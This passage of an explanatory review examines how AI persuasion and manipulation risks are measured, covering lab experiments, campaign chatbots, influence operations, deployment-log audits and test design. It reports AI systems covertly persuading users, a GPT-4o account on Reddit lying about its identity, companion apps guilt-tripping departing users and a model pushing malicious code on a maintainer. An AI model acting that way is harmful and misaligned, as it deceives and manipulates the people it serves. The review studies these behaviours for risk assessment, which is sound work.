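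The model in the 8.8% group was still trying to persuade people without telling them, so that rate doesn't describe ordinary use either. To approximate ordinary use more closely, the researchers generated conversations between Gemini and another AI model that played the user. When Gemini's only instruction was to help the user reach a decision, 1.9% of its responses contained a manipulative tactic. But simulated users seem to be a poor substitute for people, since the rates in the other two conditions were 64.5% and 22.3%, each more than twice the rate with human participants.

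The figures also depend on the automated checker. It agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples. On a harder set, mostly responses that an earlier version had flagged, it agreed with ordinary human raters on only 57%. It is partly a matter of judgment whether a warning about a policy's dangers is an honest argument or an unfair appeal to fear, and a stricter or looser checker would have produced different rates from the same conversations.

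#### A persuasive baseline in health

The study's main results are odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not, and the ratio divides the odds after talking to the AI by the odds after reading the cards. A ratio of 1 means the AI did no better than the cards. By this measure the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but the underlying shares of people who had each outcome look quite different.

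| Told to manipulate, against cards | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides after the AI | 49% | 65% | 55% |
| Changed sides after the cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |
| Odds ratio | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Strengthened their view after the AI | 56% | 49% | 59% |
| Strengthened their view after the cards | 47% | 17% | 58% |
| Odds ratio | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |

The AI strengthened more people's views in health than in either of the other subjects, but so did the cards, and the odds ratio was close to 1. In finance, the AI strengthened the fewest views but had by far the highest odds ratio, because the cards strengthened so few. For this outcome, ranking the three subjects by odds ratio reverses their order by the share of people whose views the AI strengthened.

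Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards worked well because they took the form of reviews by other users, which people may find more persuasive than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards or the search results on the policy cards. If the health cards had changed only as many minds as the finance cards did, the odds ratio for changing sides would have been about 2.3 instead of 1.4, and the model would have appeared much riskier to users even though its conversations were the same.

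The cards are only part of the explanation. Participants rated the health chatbot less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive than the other chatbots, possibly because its safety training made it cautious about medical topics. With only the hidden goal, the health chatbot strengthened the views of 50% of participants, significantly fewer than the cards did.

Every group received some information, so the study can't show how many people would have changed their answers without it. Some probably would have, because participants counted as having changed sides whenever they crossed the midpoint of the 100-point scale. A move from 49 to 51 was enough, while a much larger move from 0 to 45 did not count.

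#### India, the UK and the US

Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed statistically significant differences, compared with 5 of the 12 between the UK and the US. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to take the actions on offer, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

These comparisons combined the AI groups with the group that read the cards, so they do not show that the AI was more effective in one country than in another. Suppose 50% of Indian participants and 30% of British ones signed a petition after reading the cards, and the same shares signed after talking to the AI. The test would show a large difference between the countries, even though the AI was no more effective than the cards in either. To compare susceptibility to the AI, researchers would need to calculate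 its effect relative to the cards separately for each country.

The materials differed as well. Indian participants discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the rights of gig workers, while British participants discussed private school taxes, high-speed rail and facial recognition. The investment funds and bonus sizes also varied. Akbulut and colleagues had good reason to adapt the tests, since few people in India have a view on British school taxes. But the adaptation makes it harder to tell whether differences in the results come from the populations or the materials. Their practical conclusion that developers should test a model in the countries where people will use it holds either way.

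### Which steps of the chain the experiments cover

The experiments let people drop out at only a few of the steps between the sending of a message and a recorded harm.

| Step | What the experiments do |
|---|---|
| Sent and received | Fix at 100%: the researchers give everyone in the AI group a conversation. |
| Noticed | Fix at close to 100%: participants are paid to read, and some studies exclude those who fail an attention check. |
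| Engaged with | Fix at 100% for the first two exchanges, or five in the DeepMind study. Participants decide how much longer to continue. |
| Complied with | Measure, as a change of view, a signature or a donation. |
| Money or belief lost | Measure in part, with small sums and invented products. |
| Reported | Fix at close to 100%: a questionnaire asks everyone who finishes. |

The experiments therefore measure compliance best. For ethical reasons, participants could lose no more than a few pounds or dollars, and people may resist harder when their savings are at stake. The experiments hardly measure whether people lose accurate beliefs. Researchers checked whether the AI's claims were true in the 2025 experiments on 707 stances and in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, but a participant who moved 10 points on rail policy did not necessarily move away from the truth.

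The results also mostly leave out people who quit. In the study of political actions, for instance, 3% to 4% of participants dropped out after being assigned to a group, and the analysis excluded them. In ordinary life, closing the chat may well be the most common response to an unwanted argument, and a risk estimate has to count everyone who does so as a failed attempt.

The setting can also change how easily people comply. In DeepMind's policy experiments, participants could not leave the browser window, which kept them from discovering that the campaign groups did not exist and from looking up anything the model told them. People at home can check a claim or ask a friend, so they might be less susceptible to the same conversation. They might also be more susceptible if they already trust a chatbot they use every day.

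Finally, most participants discussed a given subject with the AI only once. Someone who uses a chatbot daily might return to the same subject many times, and a single conversation does not show whether later ones would add to its effect or people would learn to discount what the chatbot tells them.

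## AI persuasion outside the laboratory

Outside an experiment, nobody has to talk to a persuasive chatbot. A campaign that wants to sway the public with one must first get people to start a conversation, and may have to pay to do so. The chatbot must then persuade them. These two steps correspond to receiving and accepting a message in Zaller's model. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, and compared chatbots with video advertisements.

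### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues first ran survey experiments in which a chatbot and a video of a human advocate were about equally persuasive. On one immigration policy, each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. They treated the 5 points as the lasting effect of one conversation, so it would take 20 conversations to persuade one voter. They then bought two sets of advertisements inviting people to chat, and calculated the cost of recruiting people from Prolific, an online survey panel.

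| How people were recruited | Spending on recruitment | Conversations | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ads | $200 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ads offering $1 to chat | $264 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | Not applicable | Not applicable | $2.39 | $48 |

A single statement from the user was enough to count as a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ads offering money, only 73 (0.9%) made two or more statements. Counting only those 73 conversations would raise the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $73.

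For comparison, the researchers estimated the cost of persuading people with YouTube ads that viewers can't skip. Participants in the experiments had to watch the video and were told to pay careful attention, so the effect of a real ad is probably smaller. Twelve academics and campaign practitioners guessed how much of the effect would remain in ordinary life. Their guesses ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest guess, which reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05. Persuading one voter would then take 2,000 views, which cost $100 at $50 per 1,000.

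Chatbots therefore seem cheaper, at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter. But the comparison cuts the effect of the ads to a hundredth and leaves the chatbot's effect untouched. The general formula is

cost per persuaded voter = cost per contact ÷ (experimental effect × share of the effect that survives).

| Share of the experimental effect that survives | Video ads | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,780–$7,360 |
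| 14% | $7 | $341–$526 |
| 60% | $1.70 | $80–$123 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–$74 |

The published comparison uses the top row for ads and the bottom row for the chatbot. Under the median guess for ads, they cost $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot even if the chatbot keeps its full effect. Ads are cheaper than every chatbot option if slightly more than 2% of their experimental effect survives.

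The cost per persuaded voter also depends on the price of the ads. The $50 figure per 1,000 views came from practitioners who had bought ads during the 2024 election, while Google's data suggested $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, ads would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if 99% of their effect disappeared.

Chen and colleagues chose the lowest guess because field experiments often find that campaigns have minimal effects, and because experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. Both are also reasons to discount the chatbot's effect. That effect may deserve a smaller discount, because a viewer can ignore an ad while it plays, but someone who types a reply must be paying at least some attention. However, the researchers found from the transcripts that people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage than the Prolific participants. They did not measure whether the Meta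 recruits changed their minds.

Better models would not change the ranking much. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, newer chatbots had about one and a half times the effect of an immigration ad. If the same share of each effect survived, the cheapest chatbot option would still cost about 32 times as much per persuaded voter as the ad. In the unpaid Meta campaign, only 5 cents of the $3.68 cost per conversation went to running the model, and the rest was spent getting people to talk to it.

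Recruitment also limits the scale of AI persuasion. Chen and colleagues estimated that talking to all of Prolific's roughly 110,000 active American users would gain 5,500 votes. Showing the paid ad to 130 million adults on Meta would gain about 57,000 votes. They consider this a likely upper limit because people respond more readily to a university than to other advertisers. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes at the 1% discount, or 294,000 at the median discount.

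Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites the cost comparison as a sign that persuasion is now very cheap, at least in theory, but the comparison is weak support for that claim. The response to the ads is better evidence because it doesn't require guessing how laboratory effects carry over. It suggests that about 99 in 100 people will ignore an invitation to chat, even when offered a dollar.

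### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

An operator could avoid the cost of recruitment by influencing people through a chatbot they already use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a field experiment with 3,160 participants. They randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally
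- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

The 0.034 is an average over everyone who had the modified chatbot, including people who never mentioned the policy. As with the New Haven canvassers, dividing this average by the share of people reached gives the effect on those reached:

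| Share of participants with whom the policy came up | Average effect on those participants |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 standard deviations |
| 9.4% | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0.034 |

If only about one participant in eleven discussed the policy with the chatbot, the covert arguments were as persuasive as the open conversation, and low exposure explains the whole difference. If every participant discussed it, the covert arguments were weak. Both explanations are plausible. People mostly use chatbots for practical tasks, few of which lead to a discussion of one particular economic policy. A chatbot that has to hide its purpose also can't fill an answer with arguments, and in the experiments with debaters, conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive. Counting the conversations in which the chatbot argued for the policy would show how much each explanation contributes.

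Timing could also affect the comparison. The effects of covert arguments in the first week had seven weeks to fade, while the open conversation came at the end, so a questionnaire given soon afterwards would have measured its effect before it faded. The covert effect is also small, which makes it hard to measure precisely. If the three groups were of equal size, the margin of error on a difference between two of them would be about 0.09 standard deviations, before any adjustment for people's earlier answers. The covert effect could then be zero, or more than three times the estimate.

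Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. They are right about survey results used to forecast the total effect on the public. But the results still seem accurate as estimates of susceptibility, since the 21 points from the open conversation are close to what the 2026 survey experiments found.

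The result also covers only one topic, which users had to raise themselves. An operator could have the chatbot bring the subject up, or choose a subject that people often ask about, such as their health. A small average effect can still involve many people. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and 1% of that is 1.2 million people. The number would be smaller for an operator who favored one side, because many users would already agree.

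### Chatbots that text voters

In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used AI to text voters, which is cheaper than paying for each conversation. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the campaigns gave chatbots approved material and could hold thousands of conversations in a day. The chatbots recorded what voters cared about and sometimes tried to change their minds.

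Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites CBS's report of one campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters responded. Of those who responded, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every 1,000 voters targeted.

Before an April 2026 election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, sent texts from a "virtual assistant" to voters it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 responded, a rate of about 0.9% (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026).

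In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political said 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. According to the same article, 5% to 10% of people respond. Both could be right if each person received several texts, or if the firm didn't count short replies as conversations. These figures come from companies and groups with a product or strategy to promote, so they are unlikely to be too low.

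The reply rate measures how many voters the AI reaches, so a low rate isn't evidence that AI is bad at persuasion. NPR reports that in almost all cases a person writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over only when someone answers. Voters who ignored that message never had a conversation with the AI, so its skill could not have affected their decision.

The effect on the people who did reply is less clear. Taylor won easily, but that doesn't show how much the texts contributed. If the conversations moved 20% of the 10,000 or so respondents, as the strongest survey results might suggest, they would have gained about 2,000 votes, or 0.2% of the people texted. A campaign could detect a gain that small only with a very large randomized comparison. Respondents may also have been unusually interested in the election, or have made up their minds since the group labeled them undecided.

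The medium could also weaken the effect of each conversation. Convos, the company that helped build the Wisconsin chatbot, advises campaigns to have their bots send a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI lost its persuasive advantage over coached debaters when it had to write at roughly their length and speed.

People can also become less willing to have a conversation when they know someone wants to persuade them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), persuasive outreach significantly reduced people's willingness to take part in the UK, by 0.23 points on the study's scale. The estimated reduction in the US was 0.18 points and not statistically significant. In both countries, people saw persuasive outreach as more of a threat to their freedom. In the field, this resistance would appear as lower exposure.

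### Propaganda accounts and a Reddit experiment

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations in Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli points out that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

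The scale measures an operation's audience, not its effect on them. An operation whose posts reached 200 people would get a low score whether it convinced all of them or none. OpenAI can report only the operations it finds, and clumsy ones may be easier to find. It may also shut some down before they build an audience. The low scores are good evidence that AI-written text does not attract readers by itself, but weak evidence about how it affects the people who read it.

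Tadepalli also argues from experience that bot accounts are common on Twitter but show no sign of changing anyone's mind. That experience is a biased sample, because the accounts that people recognize as bots are the least convincing ones. Someone persuaded by a bot probably thinks they read a good argument from a stranger. Fraud surveys miss undiscovered deceptions for the same reason.

An experiment on Reddit came closer to measuring success per contact outside the laboratory. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o post from anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users in how often they changed people's minds. They also lied freely, posing for instance as a rape victim and as a trauma counselor.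 Many people criticized the experiment as unethical because the forum's users did not know they were part of it.

In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments from the same kind of forum. Linch takes the higher Reddit result as a sign that laboratory tests underestimate AI persuasion, but the OpenAI percentile is based on how persuasive arguments seemed, and the Reddit one on whether they changed people's minds. Chen and colleagues (2025) note that these two measures rarely match. The AI on Reddit could also invent a personal history, which the arguments in the OpenAI test may not have included.

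The Reddit result still helps interpret the failed influence operations. People who post an opinion on the forum have asked for counterarguments and are likely to read them, so an AI account doesn't have to struggle for attention. An older model did very well under those conditions, but it might do much worse with people who had no wish to reconsider.

### What the logs of deployed systems show

All of this evidence concerns people or organizations that set out to persuade. Chatbots might also distort their users' beliefs when nobody has told them to, and developers can look for this in records of ordinary conversations.

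*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, used automated tools to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential". This is the risk that a conversation will lead the user to a false picture of reality, value judgments that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote personal messages that the user appeared to send word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but were more common in conversations about subjects such as relationships.

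This is a rate per conversation, so frequent users face a higher risk. If each conversation carried an independent one-in-1,000 risk, a person who had 500 conversations in a year would have a 39% chance of at least one severe case. But the cases are probably concentrated among fewer people than this calculation implies, because someone who feels persecuted is likely to bring it up repeatedly.

The study is closer to a measure of propensity than of efficacy. Logs record what the chatbot wrote and how the user replied, but seldom what the user went on to believe or do. The study also has no baseline. A person who asks a chatbot to confirm a suspicion might have held it just as firmly without the answer, or a friend might have talked them out of it. User ratings don't help identify the harmful conversations, because people rated conversations with more disempowerment potential more favorably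 than others.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) measured both how often companion apps use emotional tactics when users say goodbye and how those tactics affect users. They examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. In roughly 40% of cases, the app responded with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. The researchers then tested the tactics in controlled chats with US adults, and the most effective ones increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

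Combining the two results also requires knowing how often people say goodbye. Suppose 25 out of 100 sessions end with a farewell and the other 75 end when the user closes the app. If the app used a tactic in 40% of farewells, it would do so in 10 of the 100 sessions. Applying the 40% to every session would give 40 sessions, four times the correct number.

The outcome is also narrower than the word "manipulation" might suggest, since a few extra messages do the user little harm and an angry reply counts as engagement. Participants even said that such tactics would make them more likely to abandon the app. Still, it is rare and valuable to pair an audit with an experiment. The audit shows that the tactic occurs in products people use, and the experiment shows that it has an effect compared with an ordinary goodbye.

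Researchers can also audit the answers a deployed chatbot gives real users. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes such an audit. In the last days before the midterms, 160 people in five states asked the same election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated each answer for partisan slant. This design can show whether ChatGPT gives different people different answers, which a test with a new account would miss. But because the researchers chose the questions, it can't show how often people ask them. It also can't show whether a slanted answer changes a vote.

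### The dispute over real-world effects

Tadepalli and Simon agree that AI is highly persuasive in experiments but doubt that this matters much outside them. Simon calls persuasiveness the easy part, saying that getting someone's attention is difficult and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli adds that participants volunteer their time, probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly and treat the AI as a trustworthy source. The first of Tadepalli's points is about exposure. The other two imply that ordinary people would be less susceptible than participants even if they had the same conversations with the AI.

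Linch, writing for the research organization Forethought, rates current AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion. Linch defines persuasion much more broadly than winning a debate, to include attracting attention, building relationships and persuading large audiences, so failing to find an audience counts as failing to persuade. The rating could therefore be consistent with the finding that AI beats elite debaters in conversation.

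Linch gives more weight to a general impression that AI has had limited effects in the world than to the experiments. Tadepalli goes further and argues that if AI persuasion worked, it would be visible in elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms, and Republicans spent about 90% of that. Yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, the opposite of what a late swing caused by AI ads would produce.

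This argument has several weaknesses. AI did best in experiments that involved conversations, which ads made with AI don't offer. Polls would also already include anyone the ads had persuaded earlier in the campaign. Above all, if few voters talked to an AI, the election result would look the same however persuasive the AI was. The following figures are invented, though 1% is close to the reply rates for campaign texts.

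| | Voters who have a conversation | Net gain among them | Change in overall support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak persuader, low reach | 1% | 1 point | 0.01 points |
| Strong persuader, low reach | 1% | 20 points | 0.2 points |
| Weak persuader, high reach | 50% | 1 point | 0.5 points |
| Strong persuader, high reach | 50% | 20 points | 10 points |

Nobody could detect any of the first three effects in the result when polls miss by four points for other reasons. The midterms are therefore good evidence against the last row but barely help in choosing between the first two.

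Tadepalli reasonably replies that if this technology offered a large advantage, campaigns and intelligence agencies would have found a way to reach people with it, since they can all use it and have strong reasons to. Low reach would then be a lasting obstacle, not just a gap in the evidence. But the technology is new to campaigns. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025, and by July 2026 it had reached about half of its 2026 target of more than 100. One set of midterms this early can't show what campaigns will achieve once they learn where AI conversations work.

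Some kinds of manipulation also don't need a large audience. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that state-linked actors have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. In one AISI test, a model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. An attacker with one target can choose someone who has to read the message as part of their job, so the poor response to campaign texts offers little reassurance. AISI notes that such incidents don't show how effective AI influence is. Some of these attempts succeeded, but there is no count of the rest.

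### If people consulted chatbots about everything

Both the cost study and the eight-week experiment found small effects in conditions where persuasive conversations were rare. Such conversations could become more common even if the models do not improve. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who faced dozens of local contests, photographed the ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined at first. No campaign had paid for that conversation, and the voter was seeking advice rather than resisting an unwanted message.

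If most voters did this, the low response to ads and texts would no longer limit the reach of AI persuasion. A weak influence could then matter more than a strong one does now. In the table above, a gain of 1 point among half of all voters changes overall support by 0.5 points, more than twice as much as a gain of 20 points among 1% of them. Voters might be especially susceptible in the local contests on a long ballot, because they know little about the candidates and hear few competing arguments.

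The change would help some persuaders more than others. A campaign or a foreign government would still have to draw people to its own chatbot, or find a way to influence the answers of one they already use. The company that runs a popular chatbot would already have an audience. It could affect millions of people by changing an instruction, or unintentionally if training had left the model with a slant. Today people are protected from outside persuaders mainly because they ignore them. They wouldn't ignore an assistant they had chosen to consult, so more would depend on how the company trains it and on whether outsiders can check its answers.

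If the policy in the covert experiment came up with a tenth of participants, discussing it with all of them would raise the average effect from 0.034 to roughly 0.34 standard deviations, provided the others responded like that tenth. They might respond less, because people who raise a policy themselves may be more open to discussing it.

Susceptibility could rise or fall at the same time. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form relationships with them. But people who ask for advice every day have more chances to notice the chatbot's mistakes, and may notice if it always favors the same side. An experiment with new users, or one that lasts eight weeks, can't show which effect would be larger over several years.

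## Setting up a test: the contact, the success and the comparison

The studies described so far are hard to combine because they differ in what they count as one contact, what they count as a success and what the comparison group received. Designers of a new test of AI persuasion can specify all three in advance. These choices determine whether others can later use the result to estimate real-world risk.

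### The unit of contact

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for three months, and the chatbot sometimes tries to sell them a worthless product. They hold 12,000 conversations, in which the chatbot writes 96,000 messages. It makes 240 sales, each in a different conversation, to 150 people.

| Unit | Number | Number with a sale | Headline rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 96,000 | 240 | 0.25% |
| Conversation | 12,000 | 240 | 2% |
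| User-month (one person's use in one month) | 3,000 | 200 | 6.7% |
| User, over three months | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

The company could truthfully publish the first rate and a critic the last.

Counting each message as one contact makes sense for phishing emails, each of which has to succeed on its own, but it works poorly for a chatbot, because a sale depends on the earlier messages as well as the last one. If the chatbot split every reply in two, the success rate per message would halve even though total sales stayed the same.

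For chatbots, the conversation is usually the best unit for measuring susceptibility, because experimenters can assign people to have one and people in ordinary life decide whether to start one. The test report should also give the length of the conversations, since 50 exchanges involve more exposure than five.

A rate per user means little without the period, because it rises the longer the test lasts. Measuring per user-month fixes the period, so researchers can compare tests of different lengths or multiply the rate by a product's monthly users. But the rate still depends on how often people use the product, so it includes exposure as well as susceptibility.

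A test should therefore report the rate per conversation along with the numbers of users and months. Readers can't calculate one rate from another without knowing how the successes are spread. If every conversation had carried the same independent 2% risk, and each person had had 12 conversations, about 21.5% of users would have bought something. Only 15% did, because some people bought repeatedly.

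### Counts at every stage

A test that lets people ignore the AI should count the attempts made, the attempts delivered, the people who engaged and the successes. Here are invented results for two versions of a sales chatbot that contacts people by text.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Delivered | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| People who replied | 450 | 180 |
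| People who bought | 45 | 36 |
| Sales per person who replied | 10% | 20% |
| Sales per invitation delivered | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Version B sells to twice the share of people who reply, but it makes fewer sales overall. Its opening message may put off everyone except likely buyers, as Herley argued the Nigerian letters do. Recording only conversations would make B look like the more dangerous version, while recording only total sales would hide its higher success rate among people who reply.

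An attempt at manipulation can also fail because the model refuses the request. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instructed several models to argue for conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. Suppose a model refuses 95 requests out of 100 and persuades two people in the five conversations where it complies. It succeeds in 40% of those conversations but only 2% of all requests. The 2% rate applies while the refusals hold, but the 40% rate matters if somebody finds a way around them.

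The counts should also include people who quit partway. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with debaters and canvassers, between 3.5% and 5% of participants dropped out after being matched with a partner. In two of the four studies, fewer people dropped out of the AI and neutral-chat groups than out of the groups with human persuaders. The researchers recalculated the results under the least favorable assumptions about who had left, and the AI was still more persuasive. In a test with more dropouts, the result might not hold under those assumptions.

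### Several conversations with the same person

Participants often have more than one conversation, which saves on recruitment. The 18,978 conversations in those experiments came from 6,923 people. But someone who is trusting in one conversation is likely to be trusting in the others, so a second conversation with the same person adds less information than one with somebody new.

Statisticians call such data clustered and measure the loss of information with the design effect,

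1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of conversations per person and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two conversations with the same person. If 1,000 people have five conversations each and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The 5,000 conversations are then worth about 2,270 independent ones, and an analyst who ignored this would report a margin of error a third too small. This formula applies when each person stays in one group. If people talk to both the AI and a human, researchers can compare each person with themselves, which may be more precise.

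Conversations with the same human persuader also form a cluster. In one of the experiments, 19 canvassers held 975 conversations, and more conversations with the same 19 would do little to show how other canvassers perform. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that gave each participant and each persuader a separate starting level, known as a random intercept.

The same reasoning applies to the AI's prompts and topics. Ten thousand conversations about one policy under one prompt can give a precise result for that combination, but little evidence about any other. GPT-5's effect in the 2026 political tests nearly halved when the prompt changed. A test should therefore use several prompts and topics, even if each one gets fewer conversations.

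### Fatigue, learning and growing trust

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes how much people's responses to a chatbot can change in a month. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make versions warmer or colder toward the user. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

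In the first session of the longer trial, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Meanwhile, participants reported more sadness when conversations ended, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. A one-session test would have overstated the warm versions' lasting appeal and missed the growing attachment. The trial did not test whether attached users are easier to persuade.

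To find out, researchers could randomly vary what happens before a final attempt that is the same in every condition. The table below shows invented success rates for that final attempt, and each column assumes that only one process is at work.

| Earlier conversations | If trust grows | If people learn to resist | If people tire of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 19 helpful ones, with no attempt to persuade | 15% | 10% | 7% |
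| 19 that each include an attempt | 15% | 5% | 7% |

Participants in the middle row get to know the chatbot without seeing it try to persuade anyone, so their results help separate the effect of growing trust from that of practice at resisting. The two processes may occur together. For example, rates of 15% in the middle row and 8% in the bottom one would suggest that trust grows but that repeated persuasion attempts reduce it. Everybody should have the final conversation in the same week, so that news or the season affects all the groups equally.

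Other designs give weaker evidence on this point. Hackenburg and colleagues included a count of each participant's earlier conversations in their analysis, but participants decided how many sessions to do, and those who chose to do more may differ from the rest. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset in which participants discussed one topic with the same model over four weeks and reported after each session how far it had persuaded them. Such data show how opinions develop, but without a group that has fewer conversations, it is hard to separate the effect of the later conversations from the effects of time or repeated questioning.

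Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that short tests miss persuasion spread thinly over many sessions, but warn that participants in long trials drop out, may behave differently because they know researchers are logging their conversations, and may not be typical of users. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of participants in the four-week trial, so dropout need not be severe. A practical compromise is to run a large one-conversation test and a smaller long one, with the same final attempt in both.

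### What counts as a success

Belief change is the easiest outcome to measure and the furthest from harm. A test should also measure an action and a loss, financial or otherwise, and include a second measurement weeks later. The researchers should name one main outcome before they collect data. If the AI had no effect and they tested four unrelated outcomes, they would have a 19% chance of finding at least one statistically significant result.

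An average change in belief doesn't show how the change is distributed across people. In a study of nearly 4,000 Americans, Costello and colleagues had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories the participants were uncertain about. The AI could substantially shift average belief in either direction, but large changes were more common when it argued against the theories. A test should therefore report both the average change and the share of people whose belief changed by at least an amount fixed in advance.

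Belief change alone does not show manipulation, since a sound argument might have caused it. Researchers can address this by having the model promote something they know to be false or bad for the participant. They can also add a group in which the same model argues for the same conclusion but may use only accurate information. When Costello and colleagues imposed that restriction, the model became far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. The difference in belief change between the restricted and unrestricted groups estimates how much of the persuasion depended on inaccurate claims.

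When the outcome is money, a test needs to measure both the share of people who pay and how much they pay. An average loss of £10 could mean that everyone lost £10 or that one person in 100 lost £1,000, and the second is probably much worse. In the charity experiment, the share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among donors was about 13 pence higher. The average donation across all participants would not show on its own that both had increased.

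Sharing is a further outcome, because it affects how many other people see a claim. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts. Conversations that promoted a conspiracy theory raised belief in it but had little effect on the posts. A risk estimate that assumed every new believer would spread the theory would be too high.

The size of the lasting effect depends partly on how researchers measure it. In their 2025 cost study, Chen and colleagues averaged three immigration questions on a five-point scale. The chatbot's effect on this average fell from 0.363 points to 0.206 after five weeks, so 57% of it remained. Its effect on the share of people who supported the policy fell from about 13 percentage points to 5, so less than 40% remained. The two measures cover different questions, which may explain part of the gap. A yes-or-no measure also counts a slip from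 "agree" to "neutral" as a complete loss, while the scale counts it as a drop of one step.

About a third of the participants in that study did not answer the later survey. If the people who return are easier or harder to persuade than the rest, the effect can appear to grow or fade even if nobody has changed their mind. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore recalculated the immediate effect for only the people who returned, so that both figures described the same group.

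### Why ratings are a poor substitute

Asking people how persuasive a message seems is much cheaper than measuring whether it persuades them. Chen and colleagues criticize OpenAI for classifying its o1 model as a medium risk for persuasion based mainly on such ratings, which rarely correlate with measured effects. People may rate an argument highly when they already believe its conclusion, even though it can hardly persuade them any further.

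Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, reports an experiment in which participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI adviser, talking to another person or getting no advice. They judged the AI significantly more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups. A researcher who measured influence by the ratings would have concluded that the AI had more. The advisers may have raised some people's donations and lowered others', leaving the average unchanged, but the ratings could not reveal that either.

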